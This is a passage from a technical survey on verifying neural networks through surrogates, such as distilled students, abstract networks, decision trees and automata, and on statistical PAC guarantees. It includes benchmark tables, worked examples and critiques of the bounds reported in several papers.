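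Splitting at every ReLU took a total of 54,390 seconds on nine benchmarks. The final version first tries zonotope bounds on larger pieces and splits only when these bounds fail, which reduced the total to 1,553 seconds. The table compares results on seven of the benchmarks with those of an older method that encodes both networks as an integer program. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and the MNIST networks take images of 8 × 8 pixels.

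| Surrogate | Property proved | NNEquiv | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1_1, retrained | within 0.05 | 167 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1_1, student | within 0.05 | 85 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1_2, retrained | within 0.05 | 327 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1_2, student | within 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| MNIST, large student | within 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| MNIST, large student | equal decisions | 13 s | 26 s |
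| MNIST, larger student | equal decisions | 707 s | 386 s |

The ACAS Xu students are smaller than the originals, and the proofs cover only part of the input space. Teuber and colleagues chose regions that would be hard for the first version of their tool, and trained the students so that they would probably match the originals in some regions.

Given 900 regions known to contain inputs where two models disagree, NNEquiv found such an input in 890 of them, compared with 305 for the integer program. Adding these inputs to the training data could shrink the next surrogate's gap.

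NNEquiv handles near copies poorly. A unit and its rounded copy switch on along almost the same line, so splitting on both leaves a thin sliver between the two lines. These slivers add work and can cause numerical errors in the linear-programming solver. Teuber and colleagues recommend ReluDiff or NeuroDiff for such copies.

Small gaps are easiest to prove for copies that are little faster to verify than the original, such as a rounded network, which has just as many ReLUs. Differential verification is more useful when the full network has already been verified, because a proof of a small gap then extends the result to the compressed version that runs on a device.

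### Trees and additive models

The same calculation is much easier for simple models. In *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022) assess a new model by its maximum deviation, the largest difference between it and a reference model that people already consider safe. The search covers a "certification set" of all inputs the model could plausibly receive, including unlikely ones.

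For two decision trees, the maximum deviation is exact and needs only one comparison for each pair of leaves whose boxes intersect. Trees A and B from the section on tree ensembles can serve as an example, now as two competing models instead of two parts of a sum. Six of the nine pairs of leaves intersect:

| Pair | Values | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 4 and 3 | 1 |
| A1 and B2 | 4 and −1 | 5 |
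| A2 and B1 | −2 and 3 | 5 |
| A3 and B1 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| A3 and B2 | 3 and −1 | 4 |
| A3 and B3 | 3 and −5 | 8 |

The maximum deviation is 8. Subtracting the trees' separate ranges would give 9, by combining A1 with B3, which no input can reach together.

Generalised additive models, which add up one function per feature, are also easy to compare with a tree. The tree is constant on each leaf, so the largest deviation there occurs at the additive model's maximum or minimum, which can be found by optimising each feature separately. For tree ensembles, Wei and colleagues adapt the graph method of Chen and colleagues to get bounds that tighten as the algorithm runs. In their tests, the maximum deviation did not increase with the number of trees.

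They leave methods tailored to neural networks to future work. This case is harder, for example when comparing a ReLU network with a tree that imitates it. The tree is constant on each leaf, so finding the gap there means finding the network's minimum and maximum over the leaf's box. A tree with 1,000 leaves could require up to 1,000 such pairs of queries, each verifying part of the original network. The resulting bounds are at least as informative about the network as the gap, so the tree adds nothing to the proof.

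### Relaxing only the large network

To reduce the computation, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and enclose the original function between two linear functions on each box. Marabou then checks whether the surrogate can fall below the upper linear function, or rise above the lower one, by more than the tolerance. If it cannot, the surrogate is within the tolerance of the original function everywhere on that box. If Marabou returns a spurious counterexample, the method splits the box, as in branch and bound.

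The exact solver therefore never runs on the large network. In a small enough box, most of the network's units are stable and the linear bounds are tight. For example, both units of f are on wherever x1 is at least 0.5 and |x2| is at most 0.5. In that box, f and g both equal 2.5 − 2·x1, so the gap is zero.

The drawback is that the number of boxes can grow quickly with the number of inputs. The Lorenz compression experiment from the previous section needed 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours for three inputs. A regular grid of that size would have about 152 divisions along each axis. An equally fine grid over five inputs would have about 80 billion boxes and take more than 200 years at the same speed. This estimate is rough because the method adapts its boxes to the function, but it suggests why the approach suits dynamical systems better than images.

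### A reduced cruise controller

Xiang and Shao tested their combined network on a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The original has five inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units, and the surrogate has two layers of five. The computed gap was 1.0234, in the same units as the acceleration command. Checking three seconds of driving, or 300 control steps, took 12.355 seconds with the original and 1.099 seconds with the surrogate. The surrogate's time does not include computing the gap, which the method does once, in advance.

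The published guarantee contains an error. To account for the surrogate's inaccuracy, the method widens the set of possible outputs by half the gap, but the paper's definition of the gap requires widening it by the whole gap. If the original always output 1 and the surrogate always output 0, the gap would be 1, and widening by 0.5 would miss the original's output.

Correcting this would probably not change the test's outcome. The cars start at least 83 units apart, and the required distance at their initial speed is about 52. A constant acceleration error of 1.0234 would shift the car by less than 5 units in three seconds, but the error could matter much more over a longer drive.

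### Paired networks in the 2026 competition

The 2026 verification competition introduced a file format that can describe questions about several networks at once. One of the new benchmarks, isomorphic ACAS Xu, has 50 instances and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Its name suggests pairs of networks with the same structure but different weights. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so a pair has 600.

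| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 |
| vibecheck | 34 | 4 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance, so a general-purpose verifier can now handle pairs of this size quickly. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the benchmark when they published the results, and they give no tolerance. The results therefore show that the tools can answer such questions, but not how small a gap they can prove.

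### Are the proved gaps small enough?

A surrogate's certified margin has to exceed the gap. A classifier's confidence gives a rough idea of its typical margins. Softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, assigns the top class a probability of p only if that class's margin is at least ln(p/(1 − p)). A confidence of 90% therefore implies a margin of at least 2.2, and 99% implies at least 4.6. The lowest margin over a perturbation set is usually smaller than the margin at the set's centre.

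By this measure, the tolerance of 15 for the MNIST student is far too large. Each score can be off by 15, so the margin between two scores can be off by 30. A margin of 30 corresponds to a confidence within about one part in ten trillion of certainty.

The tolerance of 0.05 for the ACAS Xu students is more promising but may still be too large. In Xiang and Shao's earlier ACAS Xu tests, no proof carried over with a gap above 0.0254. Those tests used different surrogates and input regions, so the comparison is approximate. Tighter bounds may be possible for some students, but proofs take longer as the tolerance shrinks. Teuber and colleagues found a difference of at least 0.005 for the student of network 1_2, so its tolerance cannot be lower than that.

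The compressed Lorenz network predicts a physical system, so it has no classification margin. Mathiesen and colleagues treat its gap as a disturbance of up to 0.6 that acts on the surrogate throughout a trajectory. Since small disturbances grow quickly in a chaotic system, the bound is probably useful only for short predictions.

The usable gaps for trained surrogates therefore come from networks with about five inputs, where current tools can often verify the original directly. For image classifiers, where a surrogate would save the most time, even the 64-pixel student has no usable bound on its scores. One alternative is to build a surrogate whose outputs are guaranteed to enclose those of the original, which requires no separate gap computation.

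## Surrogates that over-approximate the network by construction

If a surrogate's margin is never higher than the original network's, any positive lower bound on the surrogate's margin is also a lower bound on the network's. A certificate for the surrogate then holds for the network too, without any need to measure how much the two differ. Ordinary training cannot guarantee this condition, but a surrogate computed from the network's weights can satisfy it by construction. Researchers call such a surrogate an abstract network.

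Li and colleagues call the approach structural abstraction, because it changes the network's neurons and connections. Bound propagation is a numerical abstraction, which keeps every neuron and relaxes only its output. The two can be combined, since the abstract network still has to be verified, but the abstract network's error still lowers the certified bound.

### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons to produce a smaller, abstract network. The original network has one output, which for robustness can be a wrong class's score minus the correct class's. Because this output must stay at or below a limit, the abstract network's output must be at least as high as the original's on every input.

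Two neurons can merge safely only if they move the output in the same direction. The method therefore first splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies. It gives every copy all the incoming weights and divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so the network still computes the same function. Each copy's outgoing weights have the same sign, and each copy is either increasing (a higher value can only raise the network's output) or decreasing (a higher value can only lower it).

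Two neurons of the same kind in the same layer can then merge:

- On each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights if the neurons are increasing, and the smaller if they are decreasing.
- On each outgoing connection, it takes the sum of the two weights.

Suppose the output is ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(a + b), where a and b come from earlier ReLUs and so are never negative. Both neurons are increasing. The larger weights are 2 for a and 1 for b, so merging the neurons gives an abstract output of 2·ReLU(2a + b). This is never below the true output, because 2a + b is at least as large as both 2a − b and a + b. At a = b = 1, the abstract output is 6 and the true output is 3.

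The rule fails for negative values, so inputs that can be negative must be shifted first. In the running example, u1 = x1 + 1 and u2 = x2 + 1 lie between 0 and 2, and the two ReLUs receive u1 + u2 − 2 and u1 − u2. Merging them gives 2·ReLU(u1 + u2), which can reach 8. The margin's lower bound is then 2.5 − 8 = −5.5, much looser than the −1.5 from intervals, because the two units have opposite weights on x2.

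### Refinement after a spurious counterexample

If the verifier finds a counterexample for the abstract network, the method runs the original network on it. If the original network's output is acceptable, the counterexample is spurious, so the method undoes part of a merge and runs the verifier again. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

Suppose the example has a third neuron, ReLU(a + b/2). Suppose also that a and b lie between 0 and 1 and that the output must not exceed 6. Merging all three neurons gives 3·ReLU(2a + b), which is 9 at a = b = 1. The original network outputs 4.5 there, so this counterexample is spurious.

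Elboher and colleagues decide which neuron to separate from a merged neuron by comparing each original neuron with the merged one. They multiply the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in the neurons' values at the counterexample, and choose the original neuron with the largest product.

| Neuron | Value at a = b = 1 | Largest weight change | Change in value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
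| ReLU(2a − b) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ReLU(a + b) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b/2) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Separating the first neuron leaves ReLU(2a − b) + 2·ReLU(a + b), which is at most 5. This proves the property with two neurons instead of three.

The loop always ends, because undoing every merge restores a network equivalent to the original. The procedure is therefore complete if the verifier is complete, but on a hard problem it may have to verify many intermediate networks before it finishes.

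### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks, with Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 20 hours per query. They started by merging as many neurons as possible, which leaves at most four in each hidden layer. The medians below cover only queries that both versions solved.

| Queries | Measure | Marabou alone | With abstraction |
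|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two properties | Solved | 35 | 58 |
| | Median time | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 on local robustness | Solved | 893 | 805 |
| | Median time | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

Abstraction made the typical robustness query much faster to solve but left 88 more queries unsolved. Many of the robustness queries were probably easy, because the inputs were chosen to have a large margin. The abstract networks on which they were solved averaged 104 nodes, compared with 310 in the originals. For the other two properties, the final networks averaged 385 nodes, more than the originals, because the method starts by splitting neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

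A later tool, described in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), can also delete neurons. It cut Marabou's verification time by up to 86.3% and was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the tool by Elboher and colleagues.

Direct verification has improved even more since then. The best tools in the 2026 competition solved every ACAS Xu instance in under two minutes without a surrogate, although on different hardware and queries.

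### Replacing neurons with intervals

In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) build a separate abstract network for each perturbation set. They use interval arithmetic to find neurons whose outputs barely vary over the set, and group those with similar values. They delete these neurons and add their possible contributions to the next layer's biases, which become intervals. For example, if a neuron's output always lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and its weight to a neuron in the next layer is 2, deleting it adds the interval [0.98, 1.02] to that neuron's bias.

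The abstract network outputs a set that contains the original network's output. The method works with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. It starts with a very small network and enlarges it only if the proof fails.

On MNIST networks with layers of 256 units, at ε = 0.01, between 5% and 15% of the neurons remained, and Ladner and Althoff could still verify all the test images. On an ACAS Xu property, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. Ladner and Althoff note that an earlier interval method had reduced ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons, but its output ranges, with radii of up to 10^17, were too wide to be useful for verification.

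Much of the reduction in ReLU networks comes from neurons that are always off. Ladner and Althoff used networks with six layers of 200 units, at ε = 0.005, and varied how much a deleted neuron's output could differ from its group's value. The verified share below is relative to the original network.

| Activation | Tolerance | Neurons remaining | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0001 | 56% | 100% |
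| ReLU | 0.1 | 55% | 76% |
| Sigmoid | 0.0001 | 64% | 100% |
| Sigmoid | 0.1 | 24% | 69% |

For the ReLU network, a looser tolerance removed almost no extra neurons, but a quarter of the proofs were lost. Sigmoid units level off near 0 and 1, so many of them have nearly constant outputs that can be merged.

Such a certificate depends on both the verifier and the abstraction being correct. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a checkable proof in two parts. One part shows that the abstract network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the abstract network's output contains the original network's output. They expect these proofs to be smaller than proofs about the full network, but leave the evaluation to future work.

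### Removing neurons without changing the function

A verifier can remove stable neurons without any approximation, by deleting those that are always off and merging those that are always on into the next layer. In the running example, this reduces the network to 2.5 − 2·x1 near (0.8, 0), where both units are on.

The saving depends heavily on the size of the input region. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, found that only 4.2% of ACAS Xu neurons were stable (always on or always off) over the whole input domain. They then divided the domain into 32,768 boxes and examined 50 of them, in which an average of 70.2% of the neurons were stable. They removed another 12.3% that affected the scores but never the chosen class.

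*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) applies exact reduction to image classifiers, using CROWN to find the stable neurons. An always-on neuron is hard to delete if its layer also contains unstable neurons, because the layers before and after it would then need a direct connection. The method instead replaces all the always-on neurons in a layer with a smaller set, one for each neuron in the next layer. It adds a constant to keep the new neurons on and subtracts the constant's effect afterwards. It works backwards from the output so that the next layer is already small and fewer replacements are needed.

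The reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, and 95 times fewer in the best case. The next table gives results for α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 300 seconds per property.

| Network | ReLUs | Average time | Properties verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,536 → 992 | 101 → 90 s | 29 → 29 of 30 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,064 → 3,251 | 43 → 26 s | 26 → 28 of 29 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 11,364 → 4,655 | 40 → 30 s | 32 → 32 of 32 |
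| CIFAR-100, large residual | 286,820 → 7,207 | 14 → 6 s | 21 → 22 of 24 |

Across all 12 networks, α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times faster after the reduction and verified 346 of 359 properties instead of 335. The speed-up is much smaller than the reduction in size because the reduced networks keep every unstable neuron, and these neurons cause the loose bounds and the branching.

### Abstraction compared with a current verifier

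Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether shrinking a network helps a strong verifier, because they tested with α,β-CROWN, which had won the 2021 and 2022 competitions. Their test shows a modest gain, for exact reduction only. The speed-ups reported for abstract networks that over-approximate the original were measured against slower tools. Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, and Ladner and Althoff used CORA, which came well behind α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition. These results do not establish that abstraction beats using a current verifier directly.

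Merging neurons may not help a GPU-based verifier, because it adds error to the bounds, and loose bounds are usually a bigger obstacle than the number of neurons. Exact reduction can also remove more neurons. Zhong and colleagues' exact reduction kept about 10% of the neurons in a large CIFAR-10 network. They compare this with an earlier over-approximating method, which kept 25% at ε = 0.001, even though their own perturbation was nearly eight times as large.

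Abstraction may still help where a verifier's running time rises steeply with layer width. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier that relaxes several neurons jointly, solved 42 properties on the largest networks after exact reduction, up from 11 before it.

### Reusing part of a proof

Verifiers can also save work by leaving the network unchanged and sharing proofs between similar queries. For example, certifying an image against changes to any three pixels can involve tens of thousands of queries about that image.

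The proofs share a template, a box of possible values at an inner layer. The verifier first proves that every point in the box leads to the correct class. For each new query, it propagates bounds only as far as that layer. If these bounds fit inside the box, the query is proved and the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) divides proofs in a similar way, using a pattern of on and off neurons at an inner layer.

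Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, model how much time templates can save. Suppose the network has L layers, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of queries fits inside it. If every layer takes equally long and the templates themselves take no time, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − ρ(L − k)/L).

In a seven-layer network with a template at the third layer, the speed-up is 2.33 if every query fits the template and 1.4 if half do. Building and checking templates reduces the speed-up further.

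A template at an earlier layer would save more computation but cover fewer queries. A template must also treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any query the template covers. If the unstable neurons differ from query to query, a template that covers all the queries has so many unstable neurons that the verifier probably cannot prove it. Das and colleagues therefore measure how many neurons are stable across most of the queries. Templates rarely help when this number is low, and they may not help even when it is high.

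The tests used 750,000 queries per network. An existing strategy, which always places one template at each of two fixed layers, made verification up to 1.91 times faster on some networks. On networks where few or no queries fitted a template, it was 1% to 14% slower than using no templates. FastCert instead tries 200 sample queries per image, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. It was 1.13 times faster than the fixed strategy on average, and at best 2.10 times faster than verification without templates. Where templates could not help, it was 1.6% slower on average than verification without them.

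These gains apply to two fast incomplete verifiers, one based on intervals and one on zonotopes. Das and colleagues did not test templates with complete verifiers.

Ugare and co-workers had earlier extended templates from one network to approximate copies of it, such as rounded versions. The layers after the template have different weights in the copy, so the original proof does not apply unchanged, and their method transforms the templates to suit the new network. The method relies on the copy's inner layers computing nearly the same values as the original's, but the inner layers of a student trained from scratch may not.

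## Statistical guarantees from sampled agreement

The methods in the last three sections for bounding a gap need access to the network's weights. Sampling only requires running the network and its surrogate on the same inputs, so it works for models of any size. It can establish a claim about most inputs, with a small chance of error.

### Probably approximately correct guarantees

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee might state that, with probability at least 99.9%, the surrogate agrees with the network on at least 97% of inputs. The guarantee is approximate because it allows disagreement on up to 3% of inputs, and probable because there is up to a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false conclusion.

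Only the sample is random, because the two models are fixed and so is their true rate of agreement over the input distribution. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample and applied the same test, on average at most one would reach a false conclusion.

Suppose n independent inputs give an observed agreement rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this rate is more than t above the true one is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability η gives the sample size

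n = ln(1/η) / (2t²).

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to validate surrogates. With t = 0.01 and η = 0.001, the formula requires 34,539 samples.

Fewer samples are enough if the models agree on all of them. If the true disagreement rate were at least t, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n samples would be at most (1 − t)^n. The table compares the two approaches for η = 0.001.

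| t | Samples to estimate agreement within t | Samples to show disagreement is below t, if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,382 | 135 |
| 0.01 | 34,539 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 3,453,878 | 6,905 |

Blohm (2025) explains in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* that estimating a probability takes a number of samples proportional to 1/t², while testing that it is close to zero takes roughly 1/t.

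Neither formula depends on the size of the network or the number of pixels. Both assume that the surrogate was fixed before sampling and that the samples come independently from the distribution of interest, which an attacker's inputs do not follow.

### High fidelity and nearby disagreements

Two models can agree on almost all inputs even though most inputs lie close to one where they disagree. Suppose each input has 784 coordinates, as an MNIST image does, and each coordinate is an independent standard Gaussian. The network returns class 1 if the first coordinate is at most 3.09 and class 2 otherwise. The surrogate always returns class 1.

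The first coordinate exceeds 3.09 with probability 0.001, so fidelity is 99.9%, and the surrogate is robust at any distance. But the first coordinate is positive for half of all inputs, and raising it by at most 3.09 changes the network's class for these inputs. A typical input has length √784 = 28, so this perturbation is about a ninth of the input's length. Random noise would be unlikely to produce this perturbation, because a step of length 3.09 in a random direction moves the first coordinate by only about 0.11.

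A differently shaped region of disagreement would not help, because a half-space is the best case under the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies this inequality to classification errors. At least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 3.09 of any region with probability 0.001. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result, for any model, when the data lie on a high-dimensional sphere.

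Requiring higher fidelity would not help in practice. For half of all inputs to be at a distance of at least 14 (half the typical input length) from any disagreement, the disagreement rate would have to be below about 8 × 10^−45, and confirming that would take around 10^45 samples.

Real images are not Gaussian, so these distances are only illustrative. The 2019 paper on errors in noise tested the half-space approximation around individual images, where the noise is Gaussian. For two images, the approximation predicted errors at distances of 0.081 and 0.246, and PGD found them at 0.159 and 0.189.

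### A PAC guarantee through a student

Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024), in *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, propose verifying a large teacher network by distilling it into a smaller student, using gradient alignment to transfer robustness. Assuming that a verifier can prove the student globally robust, they use learning theory to derive a number of distillation samples sufficient for a PAC guarantee on the teacher's global robustness.

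The Gaussian example shows that a robust student and sampled agreement are not enough for such a result. In it, the student is globally robust and agrees with the teacher on 99.9% of inputs, yet the teacher has an adversarial example within distance 3.09 of half of all inputs. The argument must therefore also connect sampled points to their neighbourhoods. Gradient alignment might provide this connection, but the transfer theorem by Shao and colleagues requires both models to be affine throughout the region, which a finite sample of values and gradients cannot establish.

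The assumption about the student is also hard to satisfy. Blohm, Indri and colleagues say in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) that existing global robustness verifiers are limited to networks with a few hundred parameters. More recent work has reached 500 ReLU neurons, but a student of that size may still be too small to imitate a large image classifier.

Even a valid guarantee of this type would exclude a small, unidentified share of inputs. It could support a claim about the teacher as a whole, but not certify the teacher's decision on a particular image.

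### Sampling inputs and verifying around each one

The 2025 paper by Blohm and colleagues gives a probabilistic global guarantee without a surrogate. All four researchers had also worked on the distillation paper. Their method draws random inputs and, for each one, measures the network's confidence (its highest softmax probability) and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A local verifier or an attack supplies the distance.

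A counterexample to global robustness is an input with confidence of at least κ but a robust distance below ρ. For each κ, the method sets ρ to the smallest robust distance among the sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. No sampled input is then a counterexample, but the method must still show that counterexamples are rare in general.

The thresholds come from the data, so the simple test for rare events does not apply directly. Blohm and colleagues instead use an ε-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every region of a given type whose probability is at least ε. (This ε is a probability, not a perturbation size.) Any region of that type with no sampled points must therefore have probability below ε. Because each region here is defined by only two thresholds, one for distance and one for confidence, the sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or classes.

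With ε = 0.0001 and an overall failure probability of 1%, the method needs 989,534 samples. For one pair of thresholds chosen in advance, the simple formula gives about 53,000, so allowing the thresholds to be chosen afterwards requires about 19 times as many samples.

Among inputs with confidence of at least κ, the share with a robust distance below ρ is guaranteed to be less than ε/p, where p is a lower bound on the proportion of all inputs that are this confident. With p = 0.01, less than 1% of the confident inputs have a robust distance below ρ. For the slower runs with a verifier, Blohm and colleagues used 31,635 samples and accepted a limit of 5%.

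The guarantees were tested on 10,000 unseen images per dataset. A run counted as consistent if the results on the test images stayed within the guaranteed limit.

| Network | Parameters | Local method | Consistent runs | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | Verifier | 50 of 50 | 8 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.7 million | Verifier | 28 of 30 | 4.1 h |
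| MNIST, fully connected | 39,000 | PGD | 44 of 50 | under 1 min |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 272,000 | PGD | 42 of 50 | 4.5 min to 2.2 h |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 9.5 million | PGD | 47 of 50 | 39 min to 5.1 h |

The PGD runs give guarantees only about the distance at which the attack succeeds. The verifier, auto_LiRPA, is sound, so its results cover every perturbation within the stated distance.

The sampled inputs were validation images with added Gaussian noise, which only approximate new images. Blohm and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains many of the 19 inconsistent runs. They also prove that if the distributions of sampled inputs and new images differ by at most Λ in the probability of any event, the limit rises from ε/p to (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ). For the PGD settings, Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and Λ = 0.005 raises it above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. *Certifying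 Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses PAC verification for global robustness, but describes the meaningful inputs with a probabilistic program.

The method avoids the problem in the Gaussian example because it checks the neighbourhood of every sampled input, whereas fidelity compares the models only at the input itself. The method could be extended to a surrogate by computing a local gap at each sample, but if the verifier can handle the original network, it is simpler to run it on that network directly.

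*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) samples inside a single perturbation set instead. Its tool, DeepPAC, fits an affine surrogate to the network on that set, with a PAC bound on the error, and then verifies the surrogate. This scales well to large networks, but the error bound may fail on a small share of the set. In the small network with the constant 1.9, the counterexamples fill only 2.6% of the square, so a bound that may fail on 3% of the set could miss all of them.

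### Trees extracted from networks

Decision trees extracted from control networks are the clearest practical cases of verifying a surrogate. VIPER, the method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trains a tree in rounds:

1. The current tree controls the system (the network does so in the first round), and VIPER records the states it visits.
2. The network labels each state with the action it would take.
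3. VIPER trains a new tree on all the data so far, favouring states where the worst action would lose the most reward.

The last step keeps the trees small. On Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967. Computing the tree's exact robust distance took under 2.9 seconds for each of five game states. For a neural network, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

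Reluplex analysed a network that took the same seven inputs as the tree, whereas the tree's teacher was a separate network that played from screen images. The comparison shows how much faster trees are to verify, but neither result is evidence about the teacher's robustness.

A simpler version of Pong, with one paddle and a wall, shows how a tree can differ from the network it was trained to imitate. Both scored perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, but Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama could not tell whether it failed from others. They repaired the tree by adding one node, and the solver proved that the new tree never loses, though this proof does not apply to the network.

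Farooq and Iqbal distilled drone-coordination networks into trees with 97.9% fidelity. They state that their framework verifies a "probabilistic abstraction, not neural policies directly", but they also prove a transfer bound. The network's collision probability is at most the tree's plus H·e, where H is the number of steps in an episode and e is the share of states on which the tree and the network disagree. The H·e term allows for any disagreement to cause a collision.

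With H = 200 and e = 0.021, that term is 4.2, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. The tree contributes 0.3%, so keeping the total below the 1% threshold would require e to be below 0.000035, a fidelity of over 99.996%. Confirming this with η = 0.001 would take about 197,000 independent samples with no disagreement.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore relied on 10,000 simulated episodes with the networks themselves. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. These simulations alone support a collision rate below 1% under the simulated conditions. The tree and the networks matched less closely on other properties. The tree model captured all three targets with a probability of 43.8%, compared with 48.2% for the networks. The disagreements were concentrated in crowded states, and only 7% occurred close to a collision, which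 may explain why the safety figures matched closely.

### Automata as surrogates

Hong and colleagues build register automata as surrogates for networks that classify sequences of numbers. A register automaton reads a sequence one number at a time, stores a few values and compares later numbers with them. For example, an automaton with one register can check whether a sequence keeps increasing. For a fixed number of registers, a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether an automaton is robust around a given sequence, even if the attacker can change the sequence's length.

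Their method repeats the following loop:

1. Fit an automaton to the network's answers.
2. Draw 600 new sequences and reject the automaton if it disagrees with the network on more than 30.
3. Where the two agree, search for a nearby sequence that changes the automaton's answer.
4. Run the network on any such sequence. If its answer changes too, the network is not robust. Otherwise, add the sequence to the training data and try again.

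If the loop accepts an automaton, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that the automaton and the network agree on at least 90% of sequences. With 90% probability, the two models agree and the automaton is robust on at least 89.5% of sequences. Hong and colleagues stress that the network may still change its answer near such a sequence.

These figures apply to one round of validation, but the loop can run for ten rounds. Each round is another chance to accept a bad automaton, so at these settings the guaranteed probability of agreement falls from 95% to 50%. Using 1,060 samples per round instead of 600 would restore the 95% guarantee.

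Across 190 combinations of task, network and distance measure, the loop accepted 38 automata, found genuine counterexamples for the network in 142 cases, and left ten cases undecided. In the decided cases, the search also produced 1,837 sequences that changed the automaton's answer but not the network's. The counterexamples are certain, but the accepted automata give only statistical evidence of agreement and do not certify the network.

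### An average that does transfer

Sampled agreement is enough when the property is an average, such as an error rate. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on a teacher's error rate from a bound on its student's. Such a generalisation bound limits how often a model misclassifies new inputs from the same distribution as its training data.

The argument starts from the probability a model gives to the correct class. If the teacher misclassifies an input, this probability is at most one half, so twice its shortfall from 1 is at least 1. The teacher's error rate is therefore at most twice its average shortfall. The teacher's shortfall exceeds the student's by no more than the difference between their probabilities, which gives

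teacher's error rate ≤ 2 × (average difference) + 2 × (student's average shortfall).

If the average difference is 0.01 and the student's average shortfall is 0.04, the teacher's error rate is at most 10%. A large difference on a few rare inputs barely changes the average but could determine the minimum margin over a perturbation set, so the worst-case transfer condition requires a bound at every point.

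Both averages have to be estimated from samples. The student is simple enough for standard theory to bound its average from the training data. Estimating the difference is harder because the teacher is complex, but it needs no labels, so Hsu and colleagues generate many extra inputs by data augmentation. If these inputs under-represent part of the real distribution, the bound multiplies the difference by a correction factor, about 4 for one of their schemes.

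The transfer is valid, but the resulting bounds are too large to be useful. For a small residual network, standard techniques bounded the gap between training and test error at about 10^15, when the actual gap was about 0.1. Distillation reduced the bound by a factor of roughly 10^10, but it remained far above 1.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it certifies individual decisions. It turns a network into a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the Euclidean distance within which this class cannot change:

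R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If p₁ is 0.999 and p₂ is 0.001, R is 3.09σ. This is the same distance as in the Gaussian example because the worst case is again a network with a flat decision boundary.

The randomness comes from the noise added to one input, not from sampling inputs from a distribution. If 6,905 noisy copies all receive the same class, p₁ is at least 0.999 with 99.9% confidence. If that bound is correct, the certificate covers every perturbation within R.

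The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which "is not itself a neural network", as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) points out. The underlying network can still have an adversarial example very close to the input, as long as few noisy copies of the input land on such examples. To get the guarantee, users have to replace the network with the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each decision.

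## Replacing the network with its verified surrogate

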